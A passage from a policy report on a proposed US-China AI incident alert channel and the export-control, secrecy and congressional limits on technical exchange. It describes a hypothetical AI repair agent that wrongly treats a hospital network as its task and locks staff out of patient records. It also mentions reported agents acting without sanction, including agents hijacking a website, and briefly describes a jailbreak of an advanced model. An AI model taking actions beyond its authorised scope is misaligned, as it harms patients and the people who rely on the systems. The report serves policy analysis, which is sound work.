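The work requires different kinds of expertise. CISA could trace an intruder through a network, while CAISI's staff would know more about how a model behaves when it misunderstands a task. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could do similar work on models but would need help from China's cyber agencies. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, industry, and military and civilian cybersecurity representatives. This would at least bring the necessary people together before an emergency.

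Testers may not always be neutral investigators. Britain's AI Security Institute has itself published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. If CAISI caused a similar incident, another American body should examine it.

### A hospital network, hour by hour

In this hypothetical case, a company in Hangzhou uses an agent built on a Chinese model to repair its clients' software. At 2 p.m. on a Saturday in Ohio, or 3 a.m. on Sunday in China, the agent wrongly treats the network of an Ohio hospital group as part of its job. It locks staff out of patient records, so the hospitals switch to paper and divert ambulances to other hospitals.

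After one hour, the hospital group calls CISA. Two hours later, investigators trace the activity to rented computers and find signs of a Chinese AI model, but they do not know who is running it. The United States already accuses China of hacking its infrastructure, so a Chinese attack seems quite possible.

| Hours after the start | No channel | Political line only | Specialists attached |
|---|---|---|---|
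| 4 | American diplomats call the Chinese embassy, where the duty officer knows nothing | The Chinese contact point acknowledges an American question | The Chinese contact point acknowledges the question and receives times and computer addresses |
| 6 | News outlets report a suspected Chinese attack | Chinese officials begin looking for the operator | Chinese specialists identify the Hangzhou company |
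| 8 | The agent continues to lock accounts | Officials find the company and wake its manager | The company stops the agent and saves its records |
| 10 | The White House discusses disabling the rented computers | The company stops the agent, and Beijing denies ordering an attack | Both teams compare the company's records with the hospitals' |
| 14 | Hospital engineers finally block the agent | American officials argue about whether to believe the denial | Specialists find the same fault at another client and warn it |
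| 30 | The company's staff return on Monday and discover the problem | The hospitals recover, but suspicion remains | Washington provisionally treats the case as an accident and continues to investigate |

The political line provides most of the immediate benefit in this case, because Chinese officials can find the company and order it to stop the agent. The specialists save two more hours. More importantly, they give American officials a reason to believe or doubt the explanation that follows. The times in this example are invented, and a real operator might be much harder to find.

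The case would also look similar at first if a Chinese intelligence service had used the company as cover. Specialists might notice missing records or an instruction that did not fit the repair job, but they might miss a careful forgery. American defenders should therefore keep protecting the hospitals and looking for other intruders while the two governments talk.

### No shared criteria, and other objections

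In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. He sees a basic weakness in the plan, however, because the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. An American warning about an agent in a Chinese power company's network might lead Chinese commanders to prepare for an attack. The alert could then worsen the misunderstanding that Bessent wants the dialogue to prevent, according to his remarks in The Straits Times.

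To start developing criteria, American and Chinese specialists could separately mark which of the summer's incidents they would have reported, then discuss their differences. They might agree quickly about an attack on a hospital and disagree about Hugging Face. The dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would also cover shared definitions and reviews after an incident. But agreed examples would not settle what a commander should conclude from a new case during a military crisis, so LaRoche's worry about the response would remain.

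The channel also has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, would therefore judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that makes rivals more transparent to each other and reduces the risk of accidental escalation. On that view, the channel can be useful without catching every incident, but it cannot make either country develop AI more carefully.

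Companies may not report incidents even to their own governments. In September, Reuters reported a "previously undisclosed" incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. A company may fear lawsuits, angry customers or a government order to withdraw its model. Governments can encourage earlier reports by being lenient with companies that come forward, and a victim's government can start the exchange without waiting for the developer. Neither measure helps if nobody has noticed the intrusion.

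False alarms could make officials stop paying attention. Suppose there are 300 incidents in a month, of which 3 deserve an alert. A screening rule catches all 3 but also wrongly selects 5 per cent of the other 297, or about 15, so five out of every six alerts are unnecessary. If specialists check the cases and reduce the error rate to 1 per cent, only about 3 of the 6 alerts are false. The extra check takes time, so the governments might label unconfirmed notices differently from urgent warnings.

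A dishonest government could also send a false alert. It might describe a deliberate attack as a runaway agent, or ask for technical details to learn how well the victim can detect intruders. The recipient can limit the damage by sharing only what is necessary to stop the agent and by refusing to treat an alert as proof of innocence. If it caught the sender lying, it would be much less likely to believe the next warning. That may not deter a government during a serious conflict, but such a government could make the same false claim through an embassy or a press conference.

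### The case for regular contact

Even a well-designed alert line fails if nobody answers. War on the Rocks notes that the United States and China have negotiated several crisis links, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. The publication still favours such links, partly because Washington and Moscow used their Cold War hotline dozens of times. Lawfare makes the same comparison and argues against waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis.

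The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wants officials and specialists to get used to talking before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) made this case after the September summit. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, had already taken part in quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Kelly and Beall write in *Ahead of Beijing* that the visitors tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground, which they consider the foundation for serious dialogue. A Chinese engineer who has met an American counterpart would at least know whom to ask for when an alert arrives.

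Godek and Elmgren cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, as support for regular meetings. They argue that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a practical benefit. The American proposal in New York fits the advice to keep the subject narrow, since the negotiators kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

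The maritime talks also show that a political dispute can interrupt regular contact. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel might last longer if the duty desks handled routine contact separately from the political talks. The desks could exchange a test message every week and practise responding to an invented incident twice a year. If a desk failed to answer a test, the governments could fix the problem before they needed to send a real warning.

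## What do the two countries' laws allow?

American law lets a CAISI scientist meet a Chinese counterpart and discuss anything already public. If the exchange includes unpublished code, a company's secrets or classified findings, the scientist may need a licence or may break the law. Officials in both countries wrote most of the relevant rules with machinery, weapons and state secrets in mind, so it is uncertain how some of them apply to AI tests.

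### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on sending goods, software and know-how abroad. A tester exports code by emailing it to Shanghai or carrying it there on a laptop. *Export*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also defines giving source code or "technology" to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export".

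Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a deemed export is treated as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a CAISI tester explains unpublished software to a Chinese engineer at a conference in San Francisco, the tester may have exported it to China. If the engineer has since become a British citizen, the export is to Britain. If she has an American green card, there is no export.

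Under *Release*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, people can release technology by talking or writing about it, or by letting a foreign person see something that reveals it. Giving someone a password to files that contain the technology requires the same permission as giving them the files.

But most such exports don't need a licence. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, BIS defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sharing technology normally requires a licence only if it is on BIS's control list and sending it to the recipient's home country would require one. Other unpublished technology falls into a residual category called EAR99. Americans can generally send EAR99 items to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a restricted list or has a forbidden purpose, such as building weapons.

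An ordinary test program, which hands out tasks, counts attempts and grades answers, is probably classified as EAR99. A bare score probably doesn't count as technology at all, because it can't be used to build or run a model.

Cyber tests are riskier to share. Entry 4D004 on the control list covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver programs that break into computers. A test kit that automates attacks could fall under this entry and need a licence to be sent to China. But the list exempts some technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. An American engineer could therefore be freer to explain how a runaway agent entered a hospital's network than to send the tools for repeating the attack.

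Being part of the government does not by itself exempt CAISI from the export regulations. They contain a licence exception for some exports by American agencies, but it is uncertain whether this would cover test code for a Chinese laboratory. BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so CAISI's chances of getting a licence might depend more on the department's policy towards China than on the details of the code.

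### Publishing first

The export regulations do not cover published information, except for some encryption software, so a CAISI scientist can discuss a public benchmark or a published paper with anyone. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also treats unpublished material as published if its author intends to publish it and either submits it to the organisers of an open conference or shares it with researchers doing fundamental research.

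CAISI might therefore need a licence to email a program to one Chinese laboratory, but not to put the same program online for all of them. Publishing harmless test code first would settle most export questions about it, if the administration allowed publication.

Another exception covers fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics, whose results researchers ordinarily publish. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* explicitly allows work by scientists at federal agencies to qualify. An agency can review their work before publication without ending the exception. But if the researchers decide to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the export rules apply to it again.

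The exception also covers only what the research produces. Unpublished source code that CAISI supplies at the start can need a licence even if the project leads to an open paper.

These conditions conflict with selective sharing. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory agree to keep their methods confidential, they may no longer be doing fundamental research. Using only prompts they intend to publish would reduce the problem.

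The regulations also have a section on "standards-related activity", which appears in Counsel Stack's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. That section could help if CAISI and CAICT worked on a published testing standard, but a private comparison of two laboratories' scores would be much harder to describe as standards work.

### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all of the items covered by the export regulations. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a CnAISDA member, on 25 March 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accuses BAAI of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

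BAAI rejected the decision, saying that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. These statements do not directly answer the accusation, because an institution can publish its research and also work for the armed forces.

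BAAI's entry requires a licence for every item that the export regulations cover, including EAR99 items, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption is slightly milder than the "policy of denial" that BIS applied the same day to several companies that build supercomputers.

BIS says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) that American companies can deal with listed organisations, though it treats any transaction as a warning sign. BAAI's listing does not stop an American from hearing a BAAI researcher describe a new test, discussing a published paper with her or joining her in fundamental research.

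The restrictions apply to BAAI's employees, even when they are on leave or visiting the United States. Working with a Tsinghua professor who also works for BAAI could therefore raise a licensing problem that working with Tsinghua itself would not. BIS does not extend the restrictions on a listed university to its students, though it advises extra checks.

BAAI's listing does not cover CnAISDA or its other members. But a CAISI official who gave a private talk to the whole network could release technology to any BAAI staff attending. The organisers would need to check who was coming or limit the talk to public material.

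BIS also wrote a rule in September 2025 to extend restrictions to certain affiliates of listed organisations, then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it could affect companies that BAAI owns. It would be unlikely to cover CnAISDA, because BAAI is a member of the network, not its owner.

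Removing BAAI from the list would be difficult. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and in some cases the Treasury, decide on changes. They can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Bessent could not remove BAAI as a concession in the AI talks if the Defense Department objected.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The June 2026 US directive against Anthropic restricted particular AI models without a general rule already in place. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to ensure compliance, which is why some accounts describe a ban on foreigners and others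 a complete withdrawal.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that applying this standard widely would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic was the company being restricted, so it had an interest in making the jailbreak sound minor.

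Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under the wording Anthropic reported, the order would also have shut out foreign testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If an ally's testers can lose access in an evening, a Chinese institute could hardly rely on an agreement to use an American model.

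The restrictions are no longer in force. By 27 June, the government had partly lifted them but still controlled which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI had also agreed to let officials screen the users of its new model. Commerce lifted the limits on both Anthropic models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

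The episode still matters for visitors to CAISI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that companies may make a deemed export if foreign employees can use a controlled model, even indirectly through another program. The same problem could arise if a Chinese researcher typed questions into such a model at CAISI, even without seeing its code or weights.

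Export law has loosened for model weights in general. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The withdrawal removed the special export classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

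CAISI still could not simply send an unreleased model to Shanghai. The weights would be unpublished and belong to the developer, and Commerce could impose a new control by letter, as it did in June.

The November rule also restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12,000,000 on BIS's scale of processing performance. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Testing one open-weight model usually takes far fewer chips, so a small joint test would be unlikely to push a data centre over the threshold by itself.

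### Government secrets and company secrets

An export licence would not allow a CAISI scientist to discuss classified tests. Executive Order 13526, which governs most American classified information, limits access to people with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. These limits apply to the secret cyber threshold unless someone with authority over it declassifies it or approves its release.

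Officials can also classify a collection of facts that would be harmless individually. Suppose CAISI shared unclassified scores for ten models, and the Chinese side already knew which of them the government had treated as dangerous. Comparing those models' scores with the others could reveal the secret threshold. Someone would therefore have to review the whole package as well as each score.

The Trade Secrets Act separately protects developers' information. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. Details of how a model works or how a tester defeated its safeguards could easily qualify as trade secrets. The developer could consent to their release, but any export controls or classification would still apply.

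### Chinese limits

State secrets can include scientific and technological information under China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024. Institutions need official approval before giving state secrets to foreigners. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. A laboratory that tests models for a ministry might hold both kinds. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 adds to the uncertainty because it covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a very broad phrase.

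The Data Security Law of 2021 also bars organisations from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval. CAISI is neither, but it is in the same department as BIS, which investigates export violations, so a cautious Chinese lawyer might recommend getting approval anyway. Exporters of "important data" also need a security assessment. Under rules from March 2024, they do not have to treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them that it is or publicly designated it as such. Scores on a public model would probably not count as important data.

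The clearest prohibition is in Chinese rules, in force since September 2021, that forbid people to share information about undisclosed vulnerabilities in network products with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If a model at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found an unknown flaw in common server software, the laboratory could tell the software's maker but not CAISI. Chinese specialists would face the same limit when writing incident alerts. It is less clear whether a jailbreak of an AI model counts as such a vulnerability.

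China also has a rule similar to the American deemed export rule. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled technology that Chinese citizens or organisations provide to foreigners, so a conversation in Shanghai could count as an export. A separate list of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, such as personalised recommendation systems.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed going much further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website or programming interface.

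China's technology export list is still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until it is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance. A Chinese laboratory could probably discuss a published test without registering, but it would have to check any unpublished test software against the draft list.

Staff of Chinese public institutions generally need approval for official trips abroad, and often for formal meetings with foreign officials. Much of this approval process follows internal rules rather than published law, so an American host may not know who has to approve a visit or why it was cancelled. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

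### The Science and Technology Agreement

The two countries also have a general agreement on scientific cooperation, which President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. Agencies make their own arrangements under the agreement, which does not fund or require any particular project. One of the earliest arrangements covered measurement and standards, which NIST's predecessor worked on.

The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024 the governments signed a protocol that amended the agreement and extended it from 27 August 2024 to August 2029. The State Department said that the amended agreement covers only basic research between the two governments and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies. The protocol also added protections for researchers and terms on sharing data fairly.

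AI safety testing appears to be outside it. The White House's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes AI and specifically names techniques for assessing it and technologies for improving its safety. A study of why test scores vary is arguably basic research, but CAISI would take a risk by relying on that argument.

The exclusion does not prohibit CAISI and a Chinese laboratory from discussing published methods outside the Science and Technology Agreement. For a binding agreement between the governments, the Case-Zablocki Act would require CAISI or its parent department to consult the Secretary of State first. The Science and Technology Agreement would not have replaced an export licence even if it had covered the exchange.

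### Four acts

The table assumes that the Chinese participant works for an organisation that is not on a restricted list, except where it names BAAI. Acts of Congress may impose further limits.

| Act | American rules | Chinese rules | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss a published benchmark | Free, including with BAAI staff | Free under export rules, but an employer may have to approve the meeting | Whether anyone adds unpublished details |
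| Send unpublished test code | Probably free for ordinary code; licence possible for cyber tools; licence needed for BAAI | May need registration or a licence | How officials classify the code |
| Share results on an unreleased model | Barred if classified, or if they contain trade secrets and the developer has not consented; otherwise a licence may be necessary | Barred for state secrets without approval and for undisclosed software flaws | How much detail turns a result into technology |
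| Host a visiting researcher | Free for public material; licence needed to show controlled technology, or any covered technology if the visitor works for BAAI | The employer will probably have to approve | Visa and security decisions |

**Discussing a published benchmark.** The scientists can discuss the benchmark's questions, scoring rules and known faults. If the Chinese scientist asks how CAISI gets higher scores, the American should check whether the answer is public before giving it. Sharing an unpublished trick for ordinary software tasks would probably not need a licence unless the listener worked for BAAI, but the trick might still be a company's trade secret.

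**Sending unpublished test code.** CAISI would first have to decide how the export rules classify the code. It could remove any attack tools, send the simple part that runs and grades the tasks, and let the Chinese laboratory write its own tasks. Publishing that part would be safer still. American export law would not restrict CAISI from receiving the Chinese laboratory's code in return, but Chinese law might restrict the laboratory from sending it.

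**Sharing results on an unreleased model.** Sharing a single unclassified score that the developer has agreed to release probably requires no export licence. A full report, with the prompts, the model's answers and a description of how testers defeated its safeguards, could contain controlled technology and company secrets, and the government might classify the parts on cyberattacks. The Shanghai laboratory would need the Chinese company's permission to share an equivalent report, and it would have to remove any undisclosed software flaws that the model had found.

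**Hosting a visiting researcher.** A Chinese researcher could attend a seminar at NIST without a licence if the speakers kept to public material. A month in a laboratory would be harder, since the visitor could see code on colleagues' screens and hear them discuss unfinished work. The Commerce Department's order on foreign visitors, DAO 207-12, requires an American host to keep a visitor away from restricted information.

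Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities* describes how a national laboratory handles visitors from listed organisations. The lab generally declines such visits, though division leaders can make exceptions. Reviewers may consider the visitor's funding, military ties, research plan and expected access to computer networks, as well as the risk of not engaging. NIST does not have to follow Berkeley's practice and could be stricter, especially with a visitor from BAAI.

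## How does Congress police engagement with Chinese AI institutions?

Congress can attach conditions to CAISI's funding, forbid particular contacts by law, and make officials explain themselves in public. Its strictest standing rule on scientific work with China covers NASA and does not name CAISI, but members have proposed wider rules that would affect CAISI's staff or the university researchers they work with. Congressional letters and hearings can also discourage contact that is legal.

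### Laws, reports and letters

Two of Congress's tools, funding conditions and statutory bans, require a new law. A funding condition bars an agency from spending money on a particular activity, and members can attach one to a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway. A statutory ban applies regardless of who is paying and can carry heavy fines.

Statutes also impose reporting duties, which allow a contact to go ahead as long as Congress is told about it. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of international agreements. Since 2023 it has also covered some non-binding documents, including those that the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee has raised in writing with the Secretary of State. If the two governments write a document setting up the AI incident channel, any of those four members could therefore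 ask for its full text, even if it is non-binding.

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts. In September 2026 the Education and State departments opened investigations of Duke University and the University of North Dakota over concerns that their reports were incomplete, inaccurate or late, according to the Select Committee on China (2026). The House of Representatives created this committee in 2023 to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and it does much of Congress's work on research ties.

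A committee chair can hold a hearing, open an investigation or send a letter without passing legislation. In October 2024 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee, wrote to the University of Michigan about its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Federal prosecutors had recently charged five former students of the joint programme with lying about a visit to a military training site. The university ended the partnership in January 2025. In July 2026 Moolenaar was still calling his state "ground zero" for such activity, in the Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026).

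His letter had no legal force, but he could follow it with a subpoena, a hearing or a bill to cut research grants, which large universities depend on.

### How the Wolf Amendment works

The clearest precedent for a rule on technical contact with China is the Wolf Amendment, a clause that Frank Wolf added to a spending law in 2011 and that Congress has repeated in later ones. Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that writes the budgets of NASA and the Commerce Department.

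The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending its funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with any Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. The same ban on bilateral work applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and later versions add the National Space Council. Congress can authorise an exception by law.

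The agencies can also certify that an activity is safe, but they must consult the FBI first. They must certify that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or information with implications for national or economic security, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has directly linked to human rights abuses. In recent versions, the certificate must reach the House and Senate appropriations committees 30 days before the activity, along with the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. The committees don't have to approve the activity, but they control the agency's budget and have a month to object.

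NASA has used this route. In 2023 it told researchers that it had certified its intention to let NASA-funded scientists apply for Moon samples collected by China's Chang'e-5 probe. In April 2025 the Chinese space agency included Brown University and Stony Brook University among the institutions it chose to borrow samples. The two space agencies also exchanged orbital data in 2021 to reduce the risk of a collision between their spacecraft at Mars. That exchange resembles an incident channel, since each side needed a few facts from the other and neither had to reveal a design.

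Officials have also applied the rule more strictly than Wolf, its author, intended. In 2013 managers at NASA's Ames centre in California turned away Chinese scientists who wanted to attend a conference on planets around other stars, and several prominent astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf told NASA that his rule restricted bilateral work and did not cover a conference open to scientists from many countries. NASA reversed the decision.

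Nobody knows how much cooperation the clause has prevented, because NASA and China did little together before 2011 and scientists leave no record of the projects they decided not to propose. China has since built a space station and brought back samples from the far side of the Moon, so the clause did not stop its space programme. Supporters can answer that the clause was meant to keep American technology out of that programme, but there is no public count of the leaks it prevented.

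### Could a similar rule cover CAISI?

Neither the Wolf Amendment nor a bill introduced by Representative Daniel Webster of Florida names NIST or CAISI. Webster's bill, which has not become law, would write similar limits into a separate law. It would cover NASA, OSTP and the National Space Council, and keep the certification and FBI consultation requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*.

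Adding CAISI would take only a few words, because the same annual spending bill funds NIST and NASA. The Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) shows that the House took up the 2026 version on 8 January as part of a larger package.

The existing clause might also apply to three CAISI officials who are reportedly due to move to the White House. It would not have applied to them at NIST, but it could if they used OSTP's money to meet Chinese testers. It could also apply to Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, if he joined the AI dialogue.

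John Holdren, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that OSTP had broken a ban on using its funds for bilateral work with China by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department argued that the ban was unconstitutional when it interfered with the president's power to conduct diplomacy. An administration that wanted OSTP in AI talks with China could use the same argument, though critics in Congress could easily cite GAO's opinion against it.

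If Congress added CAISI to the clause, CAISI would have to consult the FBI and send its certificate by early May for a June workshop with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would be tedious but possible. CAISI's testers could still meet the same people at a scientific exchange in Singapore, because many countries attend. But they could not join an emergency call two hours after a Chinese AI agent locked a hospital's records, unless Congress had written an exception or CAISI had certified such calls in advance.

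### What the Select Committee has found

For its best-known research on universities, the Select Committee's staff look for published papers that acknowledge American federal funding and have a co-author at a Chinese institution, then check that institution's links to the Chinese military. A 2024 report by the committee and the House education committee's Republicans counted nearly 9,000 joint papers published over about a decade with funding from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Around that time, the University of California, Berkeley said it had begun to give up its ownership of a joint institute with Tsinghua University, the home of CnAISDA.

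A second report, in September 2025, covered papers from the previous two years. It found about 1,400 that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners, and connected them with more than $2.5 billion in grants. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's committee determines DOD fails to protect taxpayer-funded defense research* describes one of the report's cases, a nuclear expert at Carnegie Science who worked largely on Pentagon-funded research while holding posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an institute in Hefei. The committee also found that the Pentagon did not check grants after awarding them, even when it had required the researchers to reduce a risk.

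The publication counts measure collaboration but not the risk it creates. Chinese military engineers can read a published paper whoever wrote it, so the risk is in what co-authors tell each other but leave out of the paper, which the staff cannot see in a database. The case at Carnegie Science is more worrying because one person had obligations to institutions in both countries, but a single case does not show how common such dual obligations are.

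In March 2026, Moolenaar alleged that several recipients of research-security grants from the National Science Foundation had themselves worked with scholars linked to the Chinese military, according to FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026).

That April, the committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an investigation of AI that argues China uses both legal and illegal means to acquire frontier capabilities (Select Committee on China, 2026). Staff who hold that view might be suspicious of a Chinese laboratory that asked CAISI how to draw out a model's full ability, even if the laboratory only wanted to improve its safety tests.

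Committee members disagree about where the main threat to American research comes from. At a hearing on 15 July 2026, with witnesses from the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, Moolenaar called for limits on how universities use federal money to work with restricted countries. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, and his colleagues focused on the Trump administration's treatment of science. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked how the agencies, after cuts to their budgets and staff, could do the work Congress had given them, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*.

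### Senator Hawley's bill

The most sweeping proposal would end almost all American work on AI with China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap, capable model. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he aims to cut China off from American ingenuity.

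The bill would prohibit a "United States person" from intentionally doing AI research or development in China, or "in collaboration with an entity of concern". That term covers every Chinese university, research laboratory, company and government body, so it would include all the members of CnAISDA. The bill would also ban transferring "information relating to research" on AI to or from these entities, with no exception for safety research or material that is already public.

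American citizens count as United States persons, so a CAISI scientist could break the law by comparing test results with Tsinghua. Individuals could face fines of up to $1 million and institutions up to $100 million, and violators would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years.

The bill's definition of AI is also very broad, covering any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could include a spreadsheet. The bill would ban imports of Chinese AI technology as well. Read literally, that ban might prevent CAISI from downloading DeepSeek's models for the critical evaluations that the Commerce Department has asked it to produce.

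Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could hurt American technical dominance while trying to protect it. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiList's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) still listed no further action in April 2026.

### Limits on research grants

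Moolenaar's proposals have come closer to becoming law. His SAFE Research Act would stop federal agencies from funding university researchers who are affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or who collaborate on research with someone who is. The ban would also cover links from the five years before the funding application, unless the researcher ended them within 90 days of the law's enactment.

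The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) defines hostile entities to include Chinese organisations on the Entity List, such as BAAI. The definition also covers unlisted organisations under the Chinese government's influence that support military modernisation, cyber operations or dual-use technology. A laboratory that measures how well models carry out cyberattacks might fit that description, even if it does so for safety reasons.

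The act covers awards to people at universities, so it would restrict the academics CAISI might bring into a technical channel but would not directly restrict CAISI's own employees. For example, if a professor had written a paper on secure test environments with a BAAI researcher in 2024 and had not ended the connection in time, NIST could give her a grant only by deciding that a waiver served national security. It would then have to explain the decision to Congress.

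Applicants would also have to list trips to China and participation in conferences with Chinese organisations over the previous five years. For five years after a grant ended, the researcher would need written permission from a senior official to share unpublished results with a hostile entity, but could share published results freely.

The House passed the act in 2025 in its version of the annual defence bill. The Association of American Universities and the Association of Public and Land-Grant Universities objected to its "enormously broad definitions", which they said would force universities to break off many international ties. *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the associations accepted that security required some bans, but argued that Americans gain more from research with China in areas such as global health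 than from cutting every tie. They also noted that agencies were losing many of the staff who enforce the existing rules.

In a letter published by the AAU, the associations asked negotiators to strike the act from the final defence bill. The American Physical Society also opposed it, according to the AIP, and the Senate's version of the bill did not contain it. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) confirms that the final text of December 2025 left the act out. But the newsletter *NDAA Text Released, Vote Expected Wednesday* reports that the same text extended existing limits on federal support for some international collaborations.

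Moolenaar tried again on 14 May 2026 with Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Their Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act relies more on existing government blacklists. It would ban the use of federal research funds for collaboration with listed people and organisations, and it counts joint projects, co-authorship, data sharing and staff exchanges as collaboration. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) says the ban would apply to universities, national laboratories and private recipients. Agencies could waive it for important security, scientific or public health reasons, but would have to notify Congress.

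Researchers would find this approach easier to follow because they could look up a Chinese partner before agreeing to work with it. BAAI would probably be off limits, but an unlisted laboratory would not. The Senate version went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on the day Banks introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) showed no later action as of June.

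### CAISI's statute and the defence bill

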